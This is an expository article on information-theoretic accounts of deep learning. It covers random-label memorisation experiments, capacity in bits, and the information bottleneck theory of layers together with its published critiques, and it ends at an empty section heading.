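# Information-theoretic accounts of what deep networks represent and memorise

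## The puzzle of capacity and the information theory it needs

A deep neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. The list a layer produces for a given input is called its activation, or the representation of that input. During training, an algorithm, usually stochastic gradient descent, goes through examples with known answers and adjusts the weights until the outputs match those answers. Information-theoretic accounts of deep learning describe the result in bits, using the theory of communication that Claude Shannon published in 1948. Researchers measure how much information a layer's activations contain about an input, or how much the weights contain about the training examples. They hope this will explain why a trained network also gives good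 answers on examples outside its training set. This ability is called generalisation, and a 2016 experiment made it seem much harder to explain than most people had assumed.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard image classifiers once on the correct labels and once on a copy of the data with every label replaced by a random one, so an image of a dog might be labelled "airplane". Nothing about an image predicts its random label, so a classifier can't learn anything from the copy that would help it label new images.

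Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The largest gap between the two conditions came from a reduced version of the Inception architecture with about 33 parameters per training image. The figures below are for training without regularisation, which means without techniques intended to prevent overfitting, such as a penalty on large weights.

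| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |

Guessing among ten classes gives a test accuracy of about 10%. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images and 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random training labels and scored 0.11% on test images. Zhang and colleagues did not retune any training settings for the random labels, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images made of pure Gaussian noise. When only a fraction of the labels was random, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error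 rose steadily with that fraction. So a network can learn whatever regularity remains in the labels and also memorise the exceptions.

A short theorem in the same paper makes the result less surprising, at least in terms of expressive power. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction projects the inputs onto a line so that no two coincide, places the threshold of one unit just before each point, and then solves for the output weights one at a time from left to right. For CIFAR-10 images at the size used in the experiment (28 by 28 pixels, three colours), this comes to 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number in the small Inception network. The theorem does not imply that gradient descent will find a solution that fits the labels, so the experiment was needed to show that it can.

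### What a parameter count leaves out

Classical learning theory bounds the gap between training error and test error by the capacity of the model class, which is the set of all functions the network can produce as its weights vary. One measure of capacity, Rademacher complexity, is the average degree to which the class can match random labels of plus and minus one. The experiment comes close to measuring this directly. A class that can match nearly all random labels has a Rademacher complexity near its maximum of 1, so the bound allows any test error. Every measure that depends only on the architecture has the same value in both runs of the small Inception network, so it cannot explain why the test error is 14% in one and 90% in the other.

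The part of the class that training can reach is not small in the required sense either, because the same algorithm with the same settings also reached functions that fit noise. Explicit regularisation does not explain generalisation, since removing it lowered the small Inception network's test accuracy by only about three points.

Parameter count fails in other ways too. The plain network in the table has slightly more parameters than the small Inception network and fits the training set equally well, but does far worse on new images. Having few parameters does not guarantee low capacity either. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, recall a textbook case, the family of curves sin(αx). It has one parameter, α, but its VC dimension (the size of the largest set of points that a class can label in every possible way) is infinite, because a large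 enough α makes the curve oscillate fast enough to fit the labels.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) argues that a measure of capacity that ignores the dataset is unlikely to explain generalisation. The team trained a network from 100 different random starting points, each time for a single pass over the data. On real images, the network classified many examples consistently right or consistently wrong across runs, which suggests that some of them fit simple patterns it learns early. On noise, examples differed much less in how often the network classified them correctly. Enlarging the training set also lengthened training far more for noisy inputs than for real ones.

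Not everyone accepts that there was a puzzle. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that a Gaussian process, a much older kind of statistical model, also fits noisy CIFAR-10 labels perfectly and still generalises reasonably well. He argues that existing theory covers such cases so long as it looks at the function that training found and leaves the size of the class aside. For error rates between 0 and 1, one such bound reads

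$$R(h) \le \hat R(h) + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Here R(h) is the expected error of the function h on new data, R̂(h) is its error on n training examples, K(h) is the length in bits of its shortest description, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound can separate the two runs. All 50,000 random labels can be recovered from the images and the network trained on them, so for almost any draw of the labels, describing that network takes at least about 50,000 × log₂ 10 ≈ 166,000 bits. The square root then exceeds 1 and the bound guarantees nothing, which is appropriate because the network can only guess on new data. If a network trained on the true labels could be compressed to 10,000 bits (an illustrative figure), the square root would be about 0.26.

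The bound therefore depends on the number of bits needed to describe the function rather than the number of parameters. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that description length depends on the encoding, so a function that is short in one code can be long in another. The bound still holds for any code fixed before seeing the data. But it doesn't explain why gradient descent on natural images should arrive at functions that are short in the codes people actually use, which is a large part of what needs explaining. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary in *Communications of the ACM* on the experiment, mentions many other proposed measures of a network's "effective number of parameters" and a later study that found that they correlated only weakly with generalisation.

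### Three quantities measured in bits

"How much information is in the network?" has at least three readings, and much confusion in the literature comes from sliding between them.

**Information in the activations** is the mutual information I(X;T) between the input X and a layer's activation T, with the weights fixed and the input varying. It measures how much can be learned about the current input from the layer's output, and it can differ from layer to layer.

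**Information in the weights** is how much the trained weights w reveal about the training set D, measured as the mutual information I(w;D) when both the training set and the randomness of training vary. Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, proposed it as a measure of a network's complexity in place of the parameter count, and used a penalty on it to predict when a network stops fitting random labels. It ranges from zero, when the weights are constant or are noise unrelated to the data, to the full information in the dataset, when the weights record all of it. For the small Inception network trained on random labels, it is at least the 166,000 bits in the labels and probably more, because such networks also absorb something about the images. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks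 trained first on random labels and then on fresh images; the first stage sometimes helped with the second and sometimes hurt.

**Capacity**, measured in bits, is the most that a network of a given size can store about its training data, though a network with a large capacity may store very little. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained language models on random strings until the amount stored stopped growing, and estimated a capacity of roughly 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of transformers trained on random labels. That figure is based on the largest amounts the models stored in those runs, so it is not an upper limit for the architecture.

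### Entropy and mutual information

A small example is enough for the definitions. It has four inputs, 00, 01, 10 and 11, each with probability 1/4. The label Y is the first digit, and the second digit does not affect it.

The entropy of a random variable is its average uncertainty:

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$$

The entropy is 2 bits for the four inputs and 1 bit for the label. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Conditional entropy, H(X|Y), is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. Someone who knows the first digit is still unsure of the second, so H(X|Y) is 1 bit. H(Y|X) is 0 because the input determines the label.

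Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) - H(X|Y) = 2 - 1 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

Mutual information is symmetric, so H(Y) − H(Y|X) = 1 − 0 gives the same answer. It is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It also stays the same under any one-to-one relabelling (Goldfeld and Polyanskiy, 2020, *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*). A layer that scrambled the four inputs into four unrecognisable codes would therefore still carry all 2 bits about them, even if those codes were hard to use in the next layer.

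Let T be a representation, meaning anything computed from X, possibly with added randomness. The four cases below add no randomness, so H(T|X) = 0 and I(X;T) is the entropy of T.

| T | I(X;T), bits about the input | I(T;Y), bits about the label |
|---|---|---|
| The input itself | 2 | 1 |
| The label (first digit) | 1 | 1 |
| The irrelevant second digit | 1 | 0 |
| A constant | 0 | 0 |

The two middle rows have the same first entry. One bit about the input may be the bit the task needs or a useless one, and I(X;T) is the same in both cases.

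No entry in the last column can exceed 1, because processing the input cannot create information about the label. The data processing inequality states that if T depends on Y only through X, then I(T;Y) ≤ I(X;Y). Similarly, if each layer computes its activation only from the layer before, information about the input cannot rise with depth. Achille and Soatto caution that in architectures with skip connections, which carry a signal past some layers, this holds between whole blocks but not necessarily between single layers.

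### Sufficient and minimal representations

A representation is sufficient if it keeps everything the input carries about the label, so that I(T;Y) = I(X;Y). In the table, the input and the label are both sufficient, and a copy of the input always is. A minimal representation is a sufficient one that keeps the least information about the input, which here is the label, with 1 bit. The input's second bit records only the second digit, which is called a nuisance because it affects the input but carries no information about the label. In a photograph, the lighting might be a nuisance.

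Some cases fall between the rows of the table. For example, if T is the label with an 11% chance of being flipped, it carries about half a bit of information about the input and half a bit about the label. The information bottleneck method chooses T to maximise its information about the label minus β times its information about the input.

### Code length and KL divergence

Entropy is also the average number of bits an ideal code uses to communicate an outcome, provided the code's probabilities are correct. Such a code uses −log₂ p(x) bits for an outcome to which it assigns probability p(x). A network that outputs probabilities for labels therefore defines a code for labels. A correct label takes 0.15 bits if the network gave it probability 0.9, 1 bit at probability 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, is this code length averaged over the examples.

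KL divergence is the price of using the wrong code. For a true distribution p and a code built for q,

$$KL(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

Suppose someone expects the four inputs to have frequencies 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and so assigns them codewords of 1, 2, 3 and 3 bits. If the inputs are actually equally likely, the average codeword length is 2.25 bits. This exceeds the entropy of 2 bits by 0.25 bits, which is the KL divergence. Mutual information is also a KL divergence, and equals the average, over inputs, of the divergence between the distribution of T given that input and the overall distribution of T.

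With these definitions, we can compute the three readings for a toy machine. The "network" is a table with four one-bit cells, one for each input, and training copies each input's label into its cell. Its capacity is 4 bits. If fair coin flips decide the labels anew for every training set, the cells carry 4 bits about the training set. If every training set has the same labels 0, 0, 1, 1, the cells carry 0 bits about it, because their contents are certain in advance. In either case, when the cells contain 0, 0, 1, 1, the output carries exactly 1 bit about the input.

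I(w;D) is also hard to measure in practice, because it is defined over all the training sets that might have occurred, and a researcher usually has one training set and one trained model. Morris and colleagues instead use code lengths, which are defined for a single string. They compare the number of bits needed to encode the string with and without the help of the trained model.

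## The information bottleneck account of layers

Information in the activations is easier to measure than information in the weights, because a researcher can keep one trained network fixed and feed it many inputs. The best-known account of deep learning based on information in the activations takes its central idea from a data compression method that predates today's deep networks.

### The information bottleneck objective

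Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define which part of the information in a signal is relevant. Rate distortion theory, the standard theory of lossy compression, describes the shortest code whose errors stay within a limit, but the user must first supply a function that scores how bad each error is. For speech, nobody knows the right function. Tishby and colleagues instead define the relevant information in a signal X as the information that helps predict a second variable, Y. If X is a speech recording and Y is its transcript, the relevant features are the ones that help predict the words, whereas other features become relevant if Y is the speaker's identity.

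The method computes a compressed representation T from X, possibly with some randomness, so as to minimise

$$H(Y|T) + \beta\, I(T;X)$$

Here β is the penalty per bit of information that T carries about the input. Since H(Y|T) = H(Y) − I(T;Y) and H(Y) does not depend on T, this is the same as maximising I(T;Y) − β I(T;X). Tishby and colleagues and most later papers put the multiplier on the prediction term instead, so their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.

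In the four-input example, where the label is the first digit, the objective to be minimised is 2β if the representation keeps the whole input, β if it keeps only the label, and 1 if it is constant. At β = 0, there is no penalty for keeping bits about the input, so the whole input and the label tie. Between 0 and 1, keeping only the label gives the lowest value. Above 1, the constant does, because the penalty for keeping a bit about the input exceeds the gain from predicting one more bit of the label. Keeping the label with an 11% chance of a flip gives about 0.5 + 0.5β, which is never lower than the values for both the exact label and the constant. Changing β therefore only switches the solution between the exact label and the constant, and the same happens whenever the input fully determines the label.

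A gradual trade-off requires a noisy label. Suppose the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 have label 1 with probabilities 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, respectively. The second digit now helps a little with prediction.

| T | I(T;X), bits | H(Y\|T), bits | Cost at β = 0.05 | Cost at β = 0.3 | Cost at β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both digits | 2 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| First digit | 1 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.77 | 1.27 |
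| A constant | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of these three representations, both digits are best when β is below about 0.11, the first digit is best between 0.11 and 0.53, and the constant is best above that. Representations with some randomness fall between the rows and can do better at some values of β. The information curve gives the highest achievable I(T;Y) for each value of I(T;X). Its slope at any point is the β for which that point is optimal.

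The optimal representation satisfies an equation that shows how the method groups inputs:

$$p(t|x) = \frac{p(t)}{Z(x,\beta)}\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\,KL\big(p(y|x)\,\|\,p(y|t)\big)\right)$$

The divergence is in nats, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each input goes mostly to codes t whose label probabilities resemble its own. In the noiseless example, 00 and 01 have identical label probabilities, so they get identical code probabilities, and the code drops the second digit for any positive penalty on information about the input. The right-hand side depends on p(t|x), so Tishby and colleagues solve the equation by iteration, assuming the joint distribution of X and Y is known.

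### From a compression method to a theory of layers

Tishby and Zaslavsky (2015), in *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle*, applied the information bottleneck to deep networks. The data processing inequality implies that later layers cannot recover label information lost in an earlier one. A good layer should therefore keep as much label information as possible and little else from the previous layer. They proposed comparing each layer with the bottleneck optimum at that layer's own value of β. In the convention used here, β rises with depth, so early layers keep nearly everything and late layers keep little beyond what is needed to predict the label. They also suggested that the best number of layers depends on the points along the information curve where the structure of the optimal representation changes abruptly.

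They argued that compression matters because training sets are finite. A very detailed representation can look informative about the labels by chance, and the worst-case bound on this error grows with the number of values the representation can take. They concluded that "Compression is thus necessary for generalization." I think this conclusion is stronger than the argument supports.

 A bound that grows loose for detailed representations allows them to generalise badly, but doesn't force them to.

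Ordinary training minimises cross-entropy, which corresponds to the first term of the information bottleneck objective but does not penalise I(T;X). If trained networks do compress their inputs, something other than the loss must cause the compression. Tishby and Zaslavsky drew only a hypothetical path of the layers, and wrote that there was no reason to believe that current training algorithms would reach the optimum.

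### The 2017 experiment

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, measured the path on a task with few enough inputs to enumerate. Each input was 12 binary digits, one for each of 12 points spread evenly over a sphere, which gives 4,096 equally likely patterns, or 12 bits of input entropy. The label depended only on properties that stay the same when the sphere is rotated. Rotations sort the patterns into 64 groups, and knowing a pattern's group is enough to predict its label as well as possible, so a minimal sufficient representation keeps at most log₂ 64 = 6 of the 12 bits.

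To label each pattern, they computed a rotation-invariant function of it, subtracted a threshold chosen to make the two labels about equally common, and passed the result through a steep sigmoid to get the probability of label 1. The sigmoid made the labels slightly noisy, with I(X;Y) at about 0.99 bits. They added this noise deliberately because, with noiseless labels, mutual information is the same for a simple rule and for a random assignment of labels to patterns, and the information curve loses its unique slope at each point.

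The networks were fully connected, with layer widths of 12-10-7-5-4-3-2, though one figure caption gives slightly different numbers. Their hidden units used tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Training used stochastic gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss, without explicit regularisation.

To measure information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal bins and replaced each unit's output with the number of its bin. T is the list of a layer's bin numbers, and I(X;T) is the entropy of that list. This equals 12 bits if each of the 4,096 input patterns produces a different list, and falls when patterns share lists. They computed I(T;Y) from the true label probabilities of all the patterns, including those outside the training set, so I(T;Y) reflects performance on new data.

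Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby plotted each layer as a point in the information plane, with the layer's information about the input, I(X;T), on the horizontal axis and its information about the label, I(T;Y), on the vertical. They followed the points through about 10,000 epochs (passes over the training set), and did this for 50 networks with different initial weights and training samples. At the start, the deeper layers had lost most of the label information. During the first few hundred epochs, the points rose as the layers gained information about the label. Then they drifted slowly to the left for the rest of training, as the layers lost information about the input. The 50 networks followed similar paths and ended in similar places.

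The amount of training data changed the second part of the path. When trained on 85% of the patterns, the layers mostly kept gaining label information while losing input information. With 5%, they lost label information as they compressed, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby compared to overfitting.

They also tested whether the final layers were optimal in the bottleneck sense. For each layer, they used the measured label probabilities p(y|t) and the equation above to compute the ideal p(t|x) at many values of β, then picked the β whose ideal p(t|x) was closest to the layer's actual assignment of inputs to codes. The layers were close to the information curve, at points where its slope matched the chosen β.

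Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed the leftward drift to noise in training. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from small batches of examples, so the estimate varies from batch to batch. For about the first 350 epochs, the average gradient was much larger than this variation. Afterwards the variation dominated, and the weights diffused almost at random, constrained only by the need to keep the training error low. This diffusion tends towards the distribution of weights with the highest entropy. They argued that it also maximises H(X|T), the uncertainty about the input given the layer, and so minimises I(X;T).

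They used the same reasoning to explain why depth helps. The time diffusion needs grows exponentially with the number of bits it removes, so several layers that each remove a few bits should finish much sooner than a single layer that removes them all. In their runs, networks with one hidden layer still had poor information about the label after 10,000 epochs, while networks with six hidden layers reached the full amount within 400.

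The information bottleneck account claims that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalisation, and that gradient noise causes compression. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018) tested all three claims in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* and concluded that none holds in general.

### Whether training has a compression phase

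Saxe and colleagues first reproduced the two phases with the original code. They then replaced tanh with the much more common rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. They divided the range of activations seen in training into 100 equal bins and found that information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. The contrast between tanh and ReLU also appeared with two other estimators and in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, although the MNIST results came from a single training run.

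A model with one hidden unit explains the difference. The unit multiplies a Gaussian input by a weight w and applies tanh, and the output is sorted into 30 bins of equal width. While w is small, raising it spreads the outputs over more bins, so the measured information grows. Once w is large, nearly every output is close to −1 or 1 and falls into one of the two end bins with equal probability, so the information drops towards 1 bit. With ReLU, half the inputs give zero, but the outputs for the other half spread further as w grows, so the information keeps rising.

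Training a tanh network takes it through the same sequence. With small weights tanh is almost a straight line, so the network has to increase its weights to compute anything nonlinear. Saxe and colleagues found that the activations in the last three layers of the tanh network did end up mostly in the end bins. This offers another reason why training slows in the compression phase, since units at the flat ends of tanh pass back very small gradients.

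The network itself computes with unbinned values. When Saxe and colleagues spaced the bins evenly over each unit's input instead of its output, which puts many narrow bins near outputs of −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the same tanh network. With bins as fine as the computer's numerical precision, most layers' mutual information with the input stayed at 12 bits throughout training. Without any bins or added noise, the mutual information would generally be infinite for continuous inputs. In the 2019 journal version of *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, they wrote that the claims "reflect assumptions made to compute a finite mutual information metric".

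Tishby and Schwartz-Ziv replied in the public review of the 2018 paper that it estimated mutual information wrongly, and that ReLU networks also compress when it is estimated properly. Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, gave this reply some support. They used estimators that adapt to the range of activations a network produces, and found compression in some networks whose units do not saturate. The amount of compression varied with the type of unit, and varied a lot between random initialisations of the same network. Penalising large weights increased it.

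These results show that measured compression can occur without saturation, but they do not show that every network goes through a compression phase. The objection about estimation also applies to the original experiment, whose equal-width bins are no more natural than the alternatives. It also affects the finding that layers end up near the information curve, because that finding rests on the same binned values. Saxe and colleagues did not test it, although they noted that their linear networks would allow an exact comparison.

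A later defence tries to make the missing phase compatible with the theory. Cao, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Justices for Information Bottleneck Theory*, add a term equal to zero to the objective and rearrange it. Writing β′ for their multiplier, which is on the prediction term, the result is

$$I(X;T) - \beta' I(T;Y) = (1-\beta')\,I(X;T) + \beta'\,\big[H(T|Y) - H(T|X)\big]$$

When β′ is above 1, the first term on the right falls as I(X;T) rises. Cao and colleagues conclude that the theory then favours more information about the input, and so can accommodate either one phase or two. But the bracket also depends on I(X;T), because it equals I(X;T|Y), the information T carries about the input beyond the label. In the noiseless four-input example, adding the useless second digit to a representation that already holds the label raises both I(X;T) and the bracket by 1 bit. The total changes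 by (1 − β′) + β′ = 1, so the objective gets worse by one bit whatever β′ is. The rearrangement therefore gives no reason to keep irrelevant information, and a theory that allowed both outcomes would not predict either. The paper also wrongly treats ReLU as a linear function.

The first claim holds only in a limited form. Small tanh networks measured with equal-width bins show a loss of information about the input late in training, and some other networks show one under other estimators.

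### Whether gradient noise causes compression

Saxe and colleagues tested whether noise drives the compression by training the tanh network with full-batch gradient descent, which has no randomness in its updates because it computes each gradient from the entire training set. The network compressed about as much as it had with stochastic gradient descent. ReLU networks did not compress with either method.

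The change from large average gradients to noisy ones is real, but it also occurs in networks that do not compress. Saxe and colleagues found it in ReLU networks and even in a linear network with a single hidden unit. It occurs because the gradients from most training examples point in the same direction early in training but cancel on average near a minimum of the training error. The average gradient therefore shrinks towards zero, while individual gradients remain nonzero and still vary between examples.

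They also found a gap in the theoretical argument. The high-entropy distribution that diffusion is supposed to reach describes how the weights vary between training runs, whereas H(X|T) concerns uncertainty about the input in a single network with fixed weights. Weights drawn from a high-entropy distribution need not leave much uncertainty about the input, so that step needs a separate proof. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby had written that they would present a rigorous analysis elsewhere, and *The Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Neural Networks*, the abstract of a March 2018 talk by Tishby, still attributes the optimality of trained networks to relaxation through noisy gradients.

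This is the least well supported of the three claims. The full-batch result shows that compression in the original setting does not need gradient noise. Noise may still add to compression in other settings.

### Whether compression causes generalisation

In the talk abstract *Information Theory of Deep Learning*, Tishby says that compressing the input is far more important for good generalisation than the dimension of the model class. Saxe and colleagues tested this link by looking for networks that compressed without generalising well, or the reverse. They found examples of both, as well as networks that did both and networks that did neither.

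| | Generalises well | Overfits |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses | tanh network on the original task | tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns |
| Does not compress | ReLU network on the original task; a linear network | another linear network |

Saxe and colleagues trained the linear networks, whose units output the weighted sum of their inputs, to imitate a "teacher", a fixed linear rule with some noise in its output. The mutual information in these networks can be calculated exactly, without bins, because the inputs are Gaussian and Gaussian noise is added to the hidden layer for the measurement only. Neither network in the table compressed, but one overfitted little and the other a great deal. The paper attributes the overfitting to having as many training examples as inputs, but it reports 100 of each for both networks, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

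The exact formula also shows that networks can generalise identically but have different amounts of measured information. For one linear hidden unit with weight w, a standard Gaussian input and measurement noise of variance 1, the information is ½ log₂(1 + w²) bits. At w = 1 this is 0.5 bits. Multiplying w by ten and dividing the next weight by ten leaves the network's output unchanged for every input but raises the information to about 3.3 bits.

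The tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns matches Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's result at 5%, where compression came with a loss of label information. So even the original data showed that compression is not enough for generalisation. The examples without compression suggest that it is not necessary either, at least as these estimators measure it. Chelombiev and colleagues found that only compression in the last layer correlated positively with generalisation, and that correlation cannot show whether either causes the other. A weaker claim is still defensible. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) offers a proof that controlling the information a layer keeps about the input is one way to control performance, though not a necessary one.

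Intuitively, a network must still learn to ignore inputs that contain only noise. Saxe and colleagues tested this with a linear network that had 30 relevant inputs and 70 irrelevant ones, to which the teacher gave zero weight. Information about the irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while information about the relevant ones grew. The two changes happened together, with no separate compression phase afterwards. Total information about the input did not fall, so a plot of I(X;T) would not have shown the one kind of compression that this task required.

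## What mutual information measures in a deterministic network

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby drew their curves from binned activations, and Saxe and colleagues used either binned activations or activations with added noise. The curves depend on the bins or noise, because the exact mutual information between the input and a layer of an ordinary network hardly ever changes during training.

### Why the exact value is infinite or constant

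An ordinary network with fixed weights is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activation. With finitely many inputs, I(X;T) is the entropy of the activations. If no two inputs share an activation, this entropy equals H(X), the entropy of the inputs, which is 12 bits for Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's 4,096 patterns.

Two inputs share an activation only if every unit in the layer gives the same output for both. For units such as tanh, whose output always increases with their input, this requires the weights to satisfy an exact equation for each unit. Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, note that the weights satisfying these equations form a set of measure zero, so random initialisation has probability zero of producing them. This holds even for narrow layers, because a single unit's real-valued output can take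 4,096 different values.

The same reasoning applies to the label. If every input has its own activation, the activation determines the input, and Goldfeld and Polyanskiy point out that I(T;Y) then equals I(X;Y). For every hidden layer of the 2017 network, the exact mutual information was therefore 12 bits with the input and 0.99 bits with the label, both before training and at every epoch, so all the layers stayed at the same point in the information plane.

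I(X;T) is usually infinite when the input is continuous. Suppose X is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, and T is tanh(X). T determines X exactly, including its first k binary digits, which carry k bits of information. This holds for every k, so I(X;T) is infinite. Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, prove a general version for networks of any depth. I(X;T) is infinite for almost every choice of weights if part of the input distribution has a continuous density and the units use a smooth function whose slope is always positive, such as tanh. The same is true for leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero.

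Ordinary ReLU is a partial exception, because it can map a whole range of inputs to exactly zero. Amjad and Geiger use a small network that computes ReLU(x − a) − ReLU(x − a − 0.25). Its output is 0 up to x = a, rises to 0.25 at x = a + 0.25, and then stays there. Suppose x is equally likely to fall between 0 and 0.2 or between 0.8 and 1. With a = 0.4, the output rises entirely within the gap between the two ranges, so it has only two values and carries 1 bit. With a = 0.7, the output is still rising over part of the upper range, and the information is infinite.

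When a plot for a tanh network shows a finite I(X;T) that changes during training, the changes come from the bins or the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the information curves for the 2017 model with bins of several sizes. The curves varied with bin size and converged to a flat line at the full 12 bits as the bins shrank, much as Saxe and colleagues had found with their finest bins.

### The same activations under coarse and fine bins

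Suppose a tanh unit has a single weight w and four equally likely inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3. The table gives the information the unit's output carries about the input at four values of w, with the output range from −1 to 1 divided into 4 or 100 equal bins.

| w | Activations | 4 bins | 100 bins | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.29, −0.10, 0.10, 0.29 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 0.5 | −0.91, −0.46, 0.46, 0.91 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
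| 2 | −1.00, −0.96, 0.96, 1.00 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| 5 | all within 0.0001 of −1 or 1 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 2 bits |

The four-bin estimate of mutual information rises and then falls as w grows, like the estimate in Saxe and colleagues' one-unit model. The 100-bin estimate starts to fall at a larger w, while the exact mutual information stays constant.

Coarse bins can also hide information that the network uses. At w = 0.1 the inputs 1 and 3 fall in the same bin, yet a unit in the next layer could separate them with a threshold at 0.2. If that unit computes tanh(5t) from the activation t, its outputs are about ±0.46 and ±0.90, one in each of the four bins. The binned information then rises from 1 bit to 2 bits between the two layers, an increase that the data processing inequality rules out for true mutual information.

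### The bottleneck as a training objective

The degeneracy matters even more when a network is trained to minimise the information bottleneck objective, H(Y|T) + β I(T;X). Amjad and Geiger find two defects in this approach, even when the joint distribution of inputs and labels is fully known.

One defect is that the objective gives almost no guidance for training. For a tanh network with continuous inputs, the information term is infinite for almost all weights, so almost all networks are equally bad under this objective. With a finite training set the objective is finite, but it changes only when two inputs start or stop sharing an activation. Everywhere else its gradient is zero, so gradient descent doesn't change the weights. In the table above, the exact value does not distinguish between the four weights.

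Even if the objective were easy to optimise, it would still have the other defect. Mutual information is unchanged by one-to-one relabelling, so the objective can give the same score to a convenient representation and an awkward one. Amjad and Geiger give an example in which the inputs fall into four groups along a line, labelled 0, 1, 0 and 1. They compare two networks whose outputs both determine the label and score equally on the objective. One network puts the two classes on opposite sides of 1/2, so a threshold there recovers the label. Applying the same threshold to the other network's output gives no information about the label.

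Their second example concerns robustness. Each input has two coordinates. In class 0, the first coordinate lies between 0 and 1/2 and the second is close to 0. In class 1, the first is close to 0 and the second lies between 1/2 and 1. A network that outputs the sum of the coordinates gets the same score as one that outputs only the second coordinate. But the sums for the two classes meet at about 1/2, so a little noise can push an input across the boundary, whereas the second coordinate leaves a gap of nearly 1/2 between the classes.

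Amjad and Geiger consider several repairs to the objective. Applying it to the final decision instead of the raw output makes it finite and rewards outputs from which a simple rule can determine the class. This does not make the network robust, and the information penalty then has little effect, because a decision between two classes can carry at most 1 bit. Adding random noise inside the network also makes the objective finite. They attribute the good results others have reported for bottleneck training to changes of this kind, and suggest that penalties aimed directly at simplicity and robustness may work better than a repaired bottleneck.

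### When the input determines the label

Other problems, unrelated to infinite values, arise whenever the label is a function of the input. This is true of most classification datasets, if only because each image usually appears once, with one label. Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk (2018), in *Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios*, show that in this case the information curve rises with slope 1 until I(T;Y) reaches the entropy of the label, and is flat after that.

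Every β between 0 and 1 therefore gives the corner, where the representation carries exactly the label, as in the noiseless four-input example.

Kolchinsky and colleagues also show that a representation can be on the curve without being interesting. If a label is worth 1 bit, a representation that gives the correct label half of the time and a blank otherwise carries half a bit about the input and half a bit about the label, which is optimal. On ImageNet, a representation that erases the label at random does as well on both measures as one that groups similar classes, putting border collies with golden retrievers and keeping both apart from teapots.

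Their third caveat concerns Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby's proposal that successive layers keep less label information in exchange for more compression. If a network classifies every training example correctly, its last hidden layer must determine the training labels, and by the data processing inequality, so must every earlier layer. All the layers therefore hold the same amount of information about the label on the training data, although later layers may hold less about the input. If the input almost determines the label, all three caveats still hold approximately.

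Kolchinsky and colleagues propose replacing I(X;T) in the objective with its square. On the rising part of the curve, I(T;Y) and I(X;T) are equal, so if both equal r, the objective becomes r − βr². The maximum is at r = 1/(2β) if this is below the entropy of the label, so each such β selects a different point on the curve.

They tested both objectives on MNIST, using a network with a hidden layer of two units and Gaussian noise added to its output so that I(X;T) was finite. The ordinary objective produced only three kinds of solution: an uncompressed layer that kept about 8 nats of information about the input, a layer with one tight cluster for each digit, and a layer that mapped every input to the same place. With the squared term, the number of clusters fell gradually from ten to six, three and one as β rose from 0.05 to 2. The groupings had no obvious meaning and differed between runs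 with the same β. In one run with three clusters, the digits 1 and 7 each had their own cluster and the other eight digits shared the third.

### Noise, quantisation and clusters

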